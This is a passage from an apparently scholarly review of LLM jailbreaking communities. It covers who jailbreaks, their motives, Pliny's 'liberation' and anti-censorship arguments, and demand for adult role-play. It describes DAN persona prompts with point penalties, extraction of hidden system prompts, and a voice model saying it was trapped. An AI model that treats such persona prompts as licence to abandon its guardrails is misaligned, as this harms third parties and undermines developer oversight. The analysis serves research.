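Professionals had their own space from early on. Inie and colleagues learned of an invitation-only Slack group for red team members from any company. But at least one professional team also drew on amateurs' discoveries. A member told the interviewers that the team had first tried an academic framework, then gone back to building its tools the way "literally every Twitter user" had been doing.

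A similar division exists today between BASI, the large Discord server associated with Pliny, and a much smaller group called BT6. Latent Space reports that BASI has 40,000 members, while other reporting puts the number at more than 20,000. BT6 has 28 members and vets them for skill and integrity. It calls itself a collective of white-hat hackers, meaning people who look for security flaws so that others can fix them. Anyone can join BASI without vetting, so its size is weak evidence of how many skilled jailbreakers it has.

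Programmes run by AI companies attract more experienced people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a system designed to block jailbreaks. Applicants had to say whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who make their living from rewards that companies pay for reporting security flaws. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and a noticeable share were full-time bounty hunters. Anthropic chose them from a pool of applicants, so they are not typical of the people on an open server, but their participation shows that some hobbyists were willing to work with a developer.

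Later interview studies have concentrated on professionals and academics. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners, all with a background in computer science and 15 of them PhD students. This group is much narrower than the one Inie and colleagues met, but that does not show that artists and farm workers have given up jailbreaking, because the researchers looked for participants through published red-teaming datasets and code, which hobbyists who post on Discord seldom produce. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

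### Age, country and language

Very little is known about the ages of community members. Two of the best-known early figures, Walker and Alex Albert, were 22, but journalists interviewed them because of what they had made, so they may not have been typical. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees into five age groups but did not give the years each one covered. Nearly half were in the middle group, so the very young probably did not dominate the sample.

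Among the chatbot users Grosse and Ebert surveyed, jailbreakers were slightly younger than average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment were much younger, with 64 percent aged 18 to 25. Their ages reflect how the researchers recruited them and are not evidence about who jailbreaks outside a study.

None of these sources covers children. This is a serious gap, because Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64 percent of US teenagers use chatbots. Some of them have presumably tried to get round a refusal, and some may belong to the communities, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many.

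There is no good count by country either. The only survey of jailbreaking covers the United Kingdom. Inie and colleagues list universities in the United States, Canada, Ireland and Israel among their participants' employers. Their sample spread through personal contacts in English-speaking discussions, so this range of countries was likely.

Organised events show that people in many other places will attack models when invited. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in Singapore that covered nine countries and languages, and an online event that enrolled 457 US residents. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. More than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience. Both papers studied participants in official exercises, employees or academics, so they reveal almost nothing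 about hobbyists in the same countries.

Language is the hardest of the three to assess because researchers have mostly looked for jailbreaks in English. Gasmi and colleagues, for example, collected prompts only from English-language channels. ZeroFox came across a Russian-speaking forum member, which shows that the activity extends beyond English. Large communities in Russian, Chinese or Spanish could exist without appearing in any of the published counts.

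## How much of it is curiosity, play and learning?

Early enthusiasts said they jailbroke chatbots mainly out of curiosity and for fun. Ordinary users have given the same reasons, but about half of those who had tried jailbreaking wanted information that a chatbot had refused to give them. The answers differ partly because researchers asked different groups of people, and partly because they defined jailbreaking differently.

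### Curiosity, fun and concern

Inie and colleagues divided their 28 interviewees' motives into intrinsic ones, which are interest in an activity or enjoyment of it, and extrinsic ones, which are any other reasons for doing it, such as a reward. Most interviewees had mainly intrinsic motives, although some also mentioned their careers or attention on social media.

Curiosity often began with wondering whether a model would do a particular thing. One interviewee described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and could spend an hour or two on an experiment they hadn't planned. Others were curious about more serious matters. One wanted to understand how the technology affected them personally, and another had never encountered anything in "such a gray area in terms of ethics, morality". Some used the models as a new medium for making art.

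Fun was reason enough to jailbreak a model. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Much of the enjoyment came from surprise, so even a failed attempt could be worthwhile. One person who couldn't get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil from *The Lord of the Rings* and the Marvel character Drax asked instead for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and found it more entertaining than a fight.

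Many interviewees also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One did not want OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman or anyone else to believe that the company had its models under control, and wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

The dangers interviewees mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and the ease of attacking any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One interviewee explained such an attack to someone who had shown them a website for making illustrated children's stories. That person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings. Another interviewee worried that if models improved and seldom made things up, users would forget what an invented answer looked like and stop checking.

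Concern does not fit easily among the intrinsic motives. Someone who breaks a model to warn the public wants a result, whether or not they enjoy the work. Inie and colleagues presumably grouped concern with curiosity and fun because it brought the interviewees no personal reward.

Inie and colleagues give no exact counts for these motives, but they define "most" as more than 14 of the 28 people in their study and "many" as between seven and 13. By these definitions, more than half jailbroke models simply for fun, and between a quarter and a half were concerned about harm. These figures are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, only "many" people named curiosity or play as a major motive, which is hard to reconcile with "most" doing it just for fun.

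### Motives, goals and games

Inie and colleagues also distinguish motives from goals. They define a motive as the build-up of past experience that makes a person want something, and a goal as a future result that the person can work towards and measure. For example, curiosity about a model's limits is a motive, while getting the model to answer a particular forbidden question is a goal.

A goal can look much worse than the motive behind it. A person who asks a chatbot for a drug recipe may want to make the drug, or may only want to see whether they can get past its refusal, and the prompt could be identical in both cases.

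Several interviewees treated such requests as games with a known target. The study lists eight, some involving real offences, such as making an illegal drug or evading tax. Others were absurd, such as raising the dead or turning the world into paper clips, a stock example in debates about AI risk. Five of the eight came from one interviewee, so the list is better evidence of the games' variety than of their popularity.

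Forbidden requests probably make good targets for people who jailbreak as a game, because success is easy to judge. Everyone knows the developer meant the model to refuse, so any real answer counts as a win. The player doesn't need to check whether the instructions would work, unlike someone who intended to use them.

Other interviewees wanted material to share, such as a blog post or a piece of art. One, a former improv comedian, saw publishing the output and talking to the people who responded as part of the play. Another common goal was to find risks, including security holes, biased or offensive output, and false statements. Professional red teamers shared this goal, but the two groups often judged success differently, because the professionals looked for ways a model failed while many hobbyists wanted to get it to follow their instructions.

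### The "alchemist mindset"

Jailbreakers can see that a wording works without knowing why. A language model computes its replies using billions of numbers, and even its developers usually cannot trace why it refused one request and answered a similar one. Users of a commercial chatbot know even less because they cannot see the developer's standing instructions, so they have to work largely by trial and error.

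Inie and colleagues call the resulting attitude an "alchemist mindset". Alchemists mixed substances and noted what happened without a sound theory of chemistry, and many of the interviewees approached prompts similarly. The researchers thought the popular term "prompt engineering" implied more planning than most people described. One interviewee compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people generally know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions".

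The talk of spells and demons is part of this attitude. According to the interviewee who explained it most fully, it came out of Twitter group chats and a running joke that machine learning was closer to alchemy than to science. This person liked the vocabulary because it made the activity more interesting and helped "to keep yourself honest". People who say they are casting spells remind themselves that they do not understand the result, and are less likely to believe their "own hype about these models".

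The demon metaphor can also mislead people into crediting a model with intentions, because a demon has a will of its own. Inie and colleagues cite research showing that metaphors can influence people's reasoning without their noticing. Some interviewees were aware of the problem. One liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models" but pointed out that it made the models sound human. Another spoke of subjugating AIs and later asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous.

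Interviewees in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* used the magical imagery of its title less often than they described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors, or as an object they could push into a corner. Among the examples that Inie and colleagues list, seven people used fortress images and two used religious or supernatural ones, although three gave the activity itself a magical name.

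Inie told the psychology news site PsyPost that the more senior interviewees were the most likely to use the language of magic (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*). Perhaps experienced engineers are used to systems they can take apart, and so feel the lack of an explanation more strongly. However, this is one researcher's impression of a small group, and nobody can check it because the published data do not match interviewees to their jobs.

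### Making a strange tool familiar

Interviewers have to rely on what people say about themselves, but researchers can also watch what people do. For *Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) carried out an online ethnography, a long observation of what a community's members do and say online. They followed the subreddits r/ChatGPT and r/midjourney (for users of the image generator Midjourney) when generative AI was first becoming popular.

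They interpreted what they saw using domestication, a concept from media studies that describes how people make a new technology part of ordinary life. When a family buys its first television, for instance, someone has to decide where it goes and who may watch it when. *From Tutor to Confidant* (2025), which applies the theory to students' use of ChatGPT, describes four overlapping phases. In the first, called appropriation, people experiment with a technology, influenced by public stories about it, and begin to adapt their use to their own needs.

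Heuser and Vulpius identified three playful ways in which forum users domesticated generative AI: jailbreaking, role-play and asking "what if". Much of this activity was "nontelic", meaning that people did it for its own sake. It was also highly collaborative. Users learned what the tools were partly by playing with them in front of one another, and they used the AI itself to get used to it. Their play also gave rise to new genres of post.

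This account treats jailbreaking as one of many harmless-looking games rather than a separate, hostile activity. That fits what happened on r/ChatGPT, where DAN began among role-play games and jailbreak posts declined after the chatbot had become familiar.

Domestication explains the specialist communities less well. r/ChatGPTJailbreak was still growing three years after ChatGPT's release, when the novelty had worn off for most people. Some of its members were no doubt newcomers going through the same early phase, but regulars who stayed for years must have had other reasons.

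Observers also have to infer a person's purpose from a post, which is difficult, as a South Korean example from before ChatGPT illustrates. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 screenshots of conversations with Luda, a chatbot that played a female college student. Users had posted the screenshots on a fan forum, and three native Korean speakers had labelled the apparent purpose of each conversation.

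The labellers judged that 300 of the conversations were not tests and that 109 were technical tests. Another 110 involved hate speech, harassment or attempts to "tame" the character sexually, so some of what users did for amusement was abusive. The labellers agreed only moderately overall (a kappa of 0.60) and least about which conversations were technical tests, which suggests that curiosity is hard for outsiders to recognise. The proportions are weak evidence about jailbreakers, because the forum was not a jailbreak community and Luda was a companion chatbot.

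### Can hostile prompting teach people anything?

Jailbreaking might also be useful in education if it is a way of getting to know a tool. O’Neill's *F*ck Around and Find Out* (2025) argues that deliberately provoking an AI system can help beginners understand it. The paper describes work in progress, and its evidence is a single incident in 2022, during an experiment with a bot that learned to classify animals.

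In each round of the experiment, the bot and a human teacher saw pictures of three animals. The teacher chose one and pressed a button for its category, such as "mammal", and the bot guessed which animal the teacher had chosen. The bot then adjusted its model based on whether it had guessed correctly.

One participant pressed "insect" by mistake when the choices were a pike, a lynx and an earthworm. The bot picked the lynx. Intrigued, he began entering wrong categories on purpose, and tried to predict how the bot would fail before pressing each button. He concluded that it used the number of legs in an odd way. His sabotage made him a bad teacher, but it led him to a real flaw, as the researchers had accidentally given that feature too much weight.

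O'Neill draws on the theory that people learn by interacting with technology and with one another, as well as by thinking alone. People who cannot program can experiment in this way with chatbots. O'Neill therefore planned a one-day workshop in which AI novices would try to jailbreak six chatbots using an arcade game called Hacc-Man. Over three to five sessions, small groups would alternate between playing the game and revising their ideas of how AI works, perhaps by drawing it as a creature and labelling its anatomy.

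O'Neill intended to look for signs of learning in the workshop, such as participants forming hypotheses about a model's limits, but not to measure it with tests before and after. This could show how people learn from jailbreaking, but not whether they learn more than they would from an ordinary lesson.

The animal game is also very different from a commercial chatbot. The participant in 2022 made predictions, and the researchers could compare his conclusion with the bot's actual design. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT can't check their conclusions that way. If a new wording succeeds, the user may credit the wrong change, or the model may have given a different reply by chance.

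Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did not keep organised records of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should. But one interviewee scored models in a spreadsheet, and another wrote a model's hidden instructions themselves before attacking it, so they could tell whether what the attack revealed was real.

Beginners may be even less methodical. In *Hacc-Man*, a paper on a jailbreaking game, Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) cite an earlier study in which people without AI expertise tried prompts opportunistically, not systematically. That study did not involve jailbreaking, and Valentim and colleagues wondered whether players would behave differently when the model was an enemy to defeat. Jailbreakers almost certainly learn that guardrails can fail, and many develop a feel for what works, but there is much less evidence that they learn why it works.

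### What ordinary users say

In Grosse and Ebert's UK survey, the 231 people who had tried to get round a chatbot's refusal could choose more than one reason for doing so. The published percentages are shares of all 906 regular chatbot users, so each reason looks rarer than it was among those 231.

| Reason | People | Share of all regular users | Share of those who had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
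| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting desired information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

Curiosity, fun and wanting information were about equally common reasons, and they often overlapped. Of the 231 people, 65 chose two reasons and 38 chose all three. Since 120 wanted information, at most 111, or just under half, acted only out of curiosity or for fun.

The answers the survey offered shaped these results. Grosse and Ebert originally offered only two motives, and added exploring boundaries because volunteers in an early trial suggested it. It became the most popular answer. They did not list concern about AI's dangers as an option, so the survey results do not show how many ordinary users shared that motive. Only two people gave a reason of their own, one of whom was writing a book with a gory scene.

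Entertainment was the least common motive among women who had tried jailbreaking (21 of 60), and information was the least common among men (85 of 168). The overall mix of motives did not differ significantly between men and women. But if the pattern is real, interviews with a mostly male group would make jailbreaking look somewhat more playful than it is.

A more important reason for the difference is how each study found its participants. Inie and colleagues sought out enthusiasts, whereas Grosse and Ebert questioned people who used chatbots for all sorts of purposes and had encountered a refusal. Someone who is refused halfway through a task naturally still wants the answer.

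The interviewers were studying attempts to break models or circumvent their filters, so they also left out most conversations in which people were mainly trying to get something useful done. The survey's looser definition included such conversations whenever the chatbot had at first refused, so the survey was more likely to record a wish for information.

Timing may also have mattered, since ChatGPT was still a novelty during the interviews but had been out for about a year and a half by the time of the survey. Inie told Dolan in 2025 that the study's general theory had held up well, but was referring to people's strategies and techniques, not their motives.

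### How far to trust the claim of harmlessness

None of the interviewees admitted to wanting to harm anyone or break the law, though Inie and colleagues add the qualification "according to themselves". Jailbreakers have an obvious reason to tell a researcher about curiosity or public safety rather than fraud.

The study's definition of red teaming assumes good intentions and excludes jailbreaks that people do not share openly. It would exclude someone who secretly used a jailbreak to commit a crime, even if the prompt were similar. The interviews therefore do not show how many jailbreakers mean harm.

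The survey does not fill this gap. It was anonymous, which should have made people franker, but none of the reasons it listed was harmful. A respondent who wanted help with a scam could truthfully have ticked "To obtain desired information".

Interviewees also disagreed about what counts as harm. One did not think it mattered whether an AI said racist things. Another thought inoffensive output mattered commercially but doubted that it mattered in any deeper sense. A third argued that a rude reply harms nobody if only the person who provoked it sees it, but that tricking a social media bot into insulting other people is a problem. Someone with a narrow idea of harm could sincerely call their jailbreaks harmless while posting output that others found hurtful.

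Even if someone writes a jailbreak for fun, once it is published, people who want to use the answer can copy it. One interviewee who had written about jailbreaks received a complaint that the publicity was turning them into "a new passion". The complaint was about the effect of the writing, which the interviewee's good intentions did not address.

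## What do members mean by fighting censorship and liberating AI?

Members who talk about fighting censorship or liberating AI can mean several things. Some think adults should get any information they ask a chatbot for. Others object to a few companies deciding what such a widely used tool may say. Still others believe that developers keep the model itself confined and that someone should free it. People often hold these beliefs together, but none depends on the others. For instance, someone could agree that chatbots should refuse certain requests and still want the public to choose which ones.

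Pliny the Liberator, probably the best-known jailbreaker, holds some version of all three. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted a prompt on X for "liberating" it. According to VentureBeat (2024), the liberated model would write explicit lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray.

Pliny told the outlet that people should remove the models' "chains", partly for transparency and freedom of information, and partly to make "a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI" less likely. Pliny also gave a more personal reason: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Finding a new jailbreak felt like a victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny evidently has political beliefs but also enjoys the contest, an enjoyment that many early jailbreakers described too.

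These meanings are easy to confuse. In *elder-plinius*, a short post about a podcast interview with Pliny, Downes (2025) asked whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. Censoring people would deprive them of something they are entitled to, while censoring a model would wrong the model only if it has interests of its own.

### "Information wants to be free"

Pliny used this slogan on the podcast *Intelligent Machines* in December 2025 but immediately qualified it, saying that information should be free "in most cases", with "maybe a few exceptions" (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025). The transcript is machine-generated and may contain errors.

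Pliny did not list exceptions to the principle that adults should get any information they ask for, but clearly has some. On the podcast, Pliny said that people falling in love with a chatbot was not necessarily a problem, but called a chatbot that encourages suicide "different territory". In July 2026, Pliny withheld a jailbreak. Pliny's disagreement with the companies is therefore mostly about which limits to set and who sets them.

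The podcast's hosts recognised the slogan as part of the hacker ethic, a set of ideas about openness that early computer enthusiasts shared. One host, Leo Laporte, suspected that Pliny had a hacker's background, although Pliny said they had not been technical before taking up prompting. The slogan is weak evidence of such a background because it spread far beyond hackers long ago. People usually trace it to the writer Stewart Brand, who told a hackers' conference in 1984 that information wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, but also wants to be free because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. People who quote only the part about freedom have turned the conflict Brand described into a principle.

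Applying the principle to chatbots stretches it further. Laporte's co-host Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, remarked that Pliny wanted "functionality" to be free as well as information. Laporte saw no real difference, since computing consists of information too. But a chatbot can diagnose a user's failed chemistry experiment or write a program for them, which a textbook or manual cannot do, so a right to read about something does not obviously include a right to have a machine help do it.

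The best argument for wider access is that guardrails also stop people with good reasons for asking. Pliny described someone who ran a non-profit for AI chemistry research and could no longer use Claude because its classifier, a filter that screens requests and replies, kept blocking harmless work. Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information, and was still complaining about classifiers in 2026.

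A classifier given only text will inevitably make some mistakes of this kind, because a student, a professor and a poisoner can all ask the same question. But a jailbreaker has the same difficulty. Pliny only thought the person was a chemistry professor at a large university, and Pliny is the only source for the story.

David McCarthy, the former leader of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, objects to "neutered" models. Pliny prefers the word "lobotomized". Both words imply that guardrails damage a model's abilities even for people who never ask for anything forbidden. Pliny told Latent Space that developers who put less effort into guardrails seem to produce models that score better on benchmarks than others of similar size. This is possible, but Pliny gave no figures, and such developers may differ in many other ways.

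The main objection to unrestricted access is that some of the material models refuse to provide endangers third parties. An adult who asks about a risky diet may be entitled to take the risk, but malware would harm people who never agreed to it. VentureBeat raised a milder case, the fake images of Taylor Swift made by getting round an image generator's guardrails. Pliny replied by asking whether the user, the developer or the model was responsible for such a picture. That is a fair question about blame, but the person in the picture has no say regardless of the answer.

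Pliny's main reply is that society should control dangerous actions in the physical world, which Pliny calls "meatspace". To prevent people from making methamphetamine, for example, governments can restrict sales of pseudoephedrine, one of its ingredients. The example suits Pliny's argument because the drug needs an ingredient that shops can refuse to sell, whereas malware does not. Even where such an ingredient exists, governments could restrict its sale while chatbots also refuse to help, so the success of one measure is not a reason to give up the other.

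Pliny also argues that guardrails on commercial models achieve little because a serious attacker can switch to an open-weight model, whose guardrails users can remove. Pliny concedes that guardrails might achieve more if the big developers were far enough ahead of the open models to "keep a handle on things". The best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones, so for a period after each release, guardrails might keep a new ability from people who couldn't get it elsewhere, provided the guardrails hold. Pliny says that every model so far has been jailbroken on its first day.

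A case discussed on the Latent Space podcast counts partly against Pliny's argument. Anthropic had just reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a hacking campaign. The attackers had not switched to an open-weight model, so the closed one must have offered them something worth the trouble, but its guardrails had not stopped them.

### Who decides what a chatbot may say?

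Pliny's objection to company power is easier to defend than the slogan about information, because a person can share it without believing that every answer should be available. On *Intelligent Machines*, Pliny complained that developers see themselves as "arbiters" of what is acceptable and even "of morality itself". Pliny calls chatbots "exocortexes", or brains outside the body, because people increasingly hand their thinking over to them. If more than a billion people consult the same few systems about their decisions, the companies that write the rules greatly influence what those people come to believe.

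McCarthy's suspicion is more personal and centres on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. McCarthy could agree with every one of ChatGPT's refusals and still distrust the person who controls the rules. Alex Albert, who built Jailbreak Chat, expressed a milder form of the same idea in 2023, telling The Cognitive Revolution that people wrongly assume they cannot affect AI because they are not scientists and do not work at OpenAI.

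This objection leads to a demand for openness more than for answers to forbidden questions. Pliny wants an "ingredient list" for chatbots, and keeps a public collection called Claritas of the hidden instructions that companies give their models. Mike Elgan, another host of the podcast, asked whether the collection could show how someone had altered Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to reflect Musk's views. Pliny thought it could help a great deal. If the same instructions come out of several separate conversations, they are probably genuine.

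Publishing these instructions is useful even to people who think jailbreaking is wrong, because they can then criticise a company for its actual rules. But the instructions explain only part of a model's behaviour. Much of it comes from training, which leaves no list of rules to extract, and Pliny admits that "prompt hackers" can find out only so much.

Pliny has given up a chance at prize money for the sake of openness at least once. In 2025, Anthropic held a public contest to jailbreak a system it had built. A fault in the website let Pliny reach the end without a real win, and Anthropic reset Pliny's progress. Pliny then refused to continue unless the company published the data it was collecting from contestants. Anthropic added a prize, which Pliny remembered as $20,000 or $30,000, but did not publish the data, and Pliny stayed out. This is some evidence that the talk of freedom is sincere,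 though Pliny also had little wish to start again from the beginning.

The usual reply is that a company's refusal is not state censorship. Constitutional guarantees of free speech mostly restrict governments. When ChatGPT refuses to write something, OpenAI does not punish the user or stop them from writing it themselves, finding it in a book or asking another chatbot. OpenAI may also reasonably care about what its own product writes.

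Jarvis drew a comparison with Italy in the 1470s, when a scholar offended by a printed edition of the ancient Roman author Pliny wanted the Pope to censor all books before publication. The jailbreaker who goes by Pliny called this "a perfect analogy". One difference is that a papal censor would have controlled every printer, whereas a chatbot's refusal is more like one printer turning down a job.

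Members can argue that one company's restrictions matter much more when only a handful of companies provide chatbots and a billion people use them. This is a good argument for treating a chatbot's rules as a public concern, even if "censorship" is the wrong name for them. It is a weaker argument for jailbreaking, because a jailbreak gets one user an answer without changing the rules for everyone else.

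The distinction between companies and governments has also become less clear, as the US government's order restricting access to Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. When a state requires or pressures a company to withhold something, it is no longer accurate to reply that a private business is just choosing what to sell.

### Jailbreaking as resistance

*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, explains this struggle over rules using the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of "counter-conduct", which means resisting from inside the system the way one is governed, often with the system's own tools. People who practise it want to be "governed differently", not to overthrow the authority.

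The dissertation finds this pattern in DAN, the famous persona prompt. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and play roles, and DAN instructed it to play a role that broke OpenAI's rules. The dissertation calls this "ironic obedience" because the model disobeys OpenAI by following instructions, as it was trained to do. The prompt also copies OpenAI's methods of control. OpenAI trained the model on people's ratings, and in some versions of DAN the user awards the model points and takes them away when it breaks character.

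The term "counter-conduct" fits what many jailbreakers do. They keep using ChatGPT, and much of their effort ends up improving the controls they are resisting. Pliny thinks most companies now see public jailbreaks as free data. According to Pliny's collaborator John V, several AI security start-ups collect messages from the BASI Discord server to build their own guardrails.

The dissertation's evidence is much narrower than its theory. The dissertation examines about 500 prompts and policy documents, which the author chose for close reading rather than as a representative sample. Its typology of jailbreaks draws on about 300 prompts from Shen and colleagues' published collection.

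The dissertation argues that in 2024 OpenAI began citing the European Union's AI Act as a reason for refusals, and that users responded by quoting the Act in jailbreaks as if it gave them permission. It quotes no passage in which OpenAI cites the Act. For the users' response, it cites the collection by Shen and colleagues. Such jailbreaks may exist, but they cannot have come from that collection, because the copies the dissertation lists date from May and December 2023 and the Act was not adopted until June 2024.

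In a second academic reading, jailbreaking is a way for people to recover their creativity. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, groups it with other practices that deliberately use a technology for the wrong purpose. One example is the artist Micheál O'Connell, who used automatic supermarket checkouts to buy nothing and got a receipt. Jailbreakers similarly use a chatbot in a way its maker did not intend. In Keturakis's view, this gives users back the right to behave unpredictably and to be authors.

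On this reading, jailbreaking frees the user. This fits playful jailbreaking, including the absurd requests some early enthusiasts made, better than it fits copying a prompt to get a particular answer. Keturakis read jailbreaks from two public collections, chose those that best illustrated certain features of their stories, and explicitly did not do a quantitative analysis.

Neither work interviewed the people who wrote the prompts or measured how common a belief in liberation is. A prompt's wording is poor evidence of that belief, because its writer wants the prompt to work. Keturakis considers stories of rebellion for freedom among the most effective jailbreaks, since the human writing that models learn from is full of them. A writer may therefore have used such a story without believing it. The DAN prompt, for example, describes an AI that has escaped its confines, but Walker meant the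 character to be neutral.

The beliefs of a few prominent members are well documented, partly because interviewers ask about them, but those of everyone else are largely unknown. Grosse and Ebert's survey of UK chatbot users did not include censorship or freedom among the reasons people could choose for trying to get round a refusal. Users of r/ChatGPT kept complaining about censorship, but perhaps only because refusals interrupted their work.

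### Is there anyone to free?

Pliny's remarks about freeing the model are harder to interpret than the rest. Pliny calls models "entities" and speaks of forming a bond with an "alien intelligence". When Latent Space asked how important liberation was, Pliny called it central and added, "it's not just about the models, it's about our minds too." Pliny expects people and AI to grow together, so that limits on one will also limit the other.

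On *Intelligent Machines*, Pliny summed up the message to AI companies as "set him free", according to an automatic transcript that may have misheard "set 'em free". Pliny's reason was that the model is "our Exocortex", which makes the model's freedom partly a means to the user's. A person could agree with that without thinking that a model has feelings, just as one might want to remove the restrictions from a phone.

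If the model does have interests of its own, most jailbreaks are a strange way to serve them, because the freed character in a typical prompt has to do whatever the user wants. As Keturakis puts it, the model "falls from one slavery to another". Some prompt writers seem to have noticed the problem. One version of DAN suggests that an AI is so powerful that satisfying a human's whims is no burden to it. Other versions are harsher. *Power at the Prompt* describes one in which the character ceases to exist if it loses all its points by refusing.

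A language model can continue text in many different voices, so a jailbroken reply is no more its "true" voice than a refusal is. The developer's training makes a polite assistant the usual voice, and a persona prompt makes a rebellious one more likely. If the prompt describes an AI that longs to escape, the user has asked for a reply that expresses that longing.

Keturakis's comparison with hypnosis supports this objection, although the article makes it for other reasons. In the late nineteenth century, some doctors thought hypnosis could make patients reveal what their minds normally kept hidden. But patients often described things that had never happened, and obeyed because they did not want to disappoint the hypnotist. The lesson applies to chatbots whether or not they wish to please, because getting past a refusal does not make the answer true.

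In an interview with UnHerd, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested thinking of AI as "a social collaboration" instead of a set of alien intelligences. If a model is a way of combining what many people have written, there may be nobody inside to liberate. But Lanier called this view "equally valid" and preferred it because it helps people decide what to do, without claiming that the other view is false.

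Pliny accepts part of the objection, describing a model as "kind of a mirror" and "a funhouse of mirrors". Those descriptions don't fit the idea that a jailbreak frees a model to speak honestly. Pliny also makes a more modest claim that doesn't require the model to have a true voice. In the chemist's case, the information was already in the model because the company had trained it on that material. A jailbreak can show that a model contains information it would normally refuse to give, provided that someone checks the answer.

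The argument about future conflict also still stands, because it concerns what AI might become. If later systems are sentient, it could matter how people treated earlier ones. But it is far from clear whether such a system would resent its developer's restrictions or the thousands of people who lied to it and threatened it to get around them.

### When concern for the model counts against jailbreaking

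Valen Tagliabue jailbreaks models to help make them safer and also studies AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to consider. Tagliabue was distressed after manipulating a model. This reaction shows that someone who takes a model's possible interests seriously may think the jailbreak, rather than the guardrails, could wrong it. The distress does not show that the model suffered, since people can also feel guilty about hurting a character in a game.

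Pliny also had a disturbing experience while testing a voice model, which seemed to turn hostile and kept saying that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny found this "pretty disconcerting" and connected it with "AI psychosis", a loose term for people losing touch with reality through conversations with chatbots. Pliny's account focused on how such encounters affect the person, whereas Tagliabue was distressed about having manipulated the model.

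They also differ over which treatment of a model is questionable. Pliny avoids contract work that involves "lobotomization" or changes to a model's personality, and recommends fixing security problems in the software around the model before retraining it. Pliny therefore sees the developer as the one who may be damaging the model, while Tagliabue's case suggests that a jailbreaker may also do some damage, even when the purpose is safety.

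The rules doctors developed for hypnosis offer one way to think about this. The patient had to know and consent to the purpose, and the patient, never the hypnotist, was supposed to benefit. Few jailbreaks would meet these rules, because they work by getting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Keturakis does not think the rules can apply directly to a machine. The article puts society's interests in place of the patient's and proposes that users aim to improve the system, not only to get what they want from it.

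Tagliabue's safety work could meet that standard, and so could Pliny's if it exposes dangers that developers then fix. But neither would have the model's consent, and asking for it would not help much, because a model's answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. Jailbreakers are skilled at using wording to change a model's answers.

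## What part does the wish for refused content play?

Many people who jailbreak a chatbot care more about the reply than about beating the refusal. The best-documented demand is for adult fiction and role-play. Others want offensive jokes or answers to harmless questions that a model wrongly refused, and a minority want help with wrongdoing. Nobody seems to have counted how many members of jailbreak communities want each of these, and one person may want several.

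Among ordinary users in Grosse and Ebert's survey, about half of those who had tried to get past a refusal wanted information, but many of them also chose fun or exploring limits. The published overlaps imply that roughly 17 to 82 people, or 7 to 35 percent, chose information alone. This range may leave out some people who mainly wanted the content, because someone who wanted an erotic story could have ticked "entertainment".

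### Adult fiction and role-play

The prompt-sharing site FlowGPT also hosts chatbots made by its users. For *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the site in May 2024 for chatbots tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work). They kept 376 with English descriptions and at least 1,000 conversations each. These came from 190 creators and averaged about 70,000 conversations, or some 26 million in total.

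Role-play characters were the most common type of chatbot, and many simply offered the user a fantasy companion. Other chatbots wrote stories or generated images. "Do-anything-now" bots, whose name recalls the DAN prompt, were a separate type that offered general freedom from guardrails. The typical creator was therefore offering a particular experience rather than that general freedom.

Li and colleagues also read 307 conversations that users had made public. Both users and chatbots produced sexual, violent and insulting content, and some chatbots produced explicit material the user had not asked for. An explicit transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the user wanted. The study cannot show what share of FlowGPT's users wanted adult content, because the researchers searched only for adult chatbots and counted conversations instead of people.

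Role-play is also popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that it accounted for about 52 percent of the text that open-weight models processed there. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put games, creative dialogue and adult material in one category, so much of this role-play may be innocent. The figure also measures text rather than users, so one person who role-plays for hours can outweigh dozens who ask a quick question.

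People who want this material often resent having to justify it. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, the forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members used "uncensored" models, which have been altered to refuse less, for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. They called commercial filters "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They defended erotic role-play as an outlet and as safer than conventional pornography. The researchers looked for themes in heavily discussed threads, so the study explains these members' reasons but does not show how many shared them.

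### Wrong refusals, offensive jokes and wrongdoing

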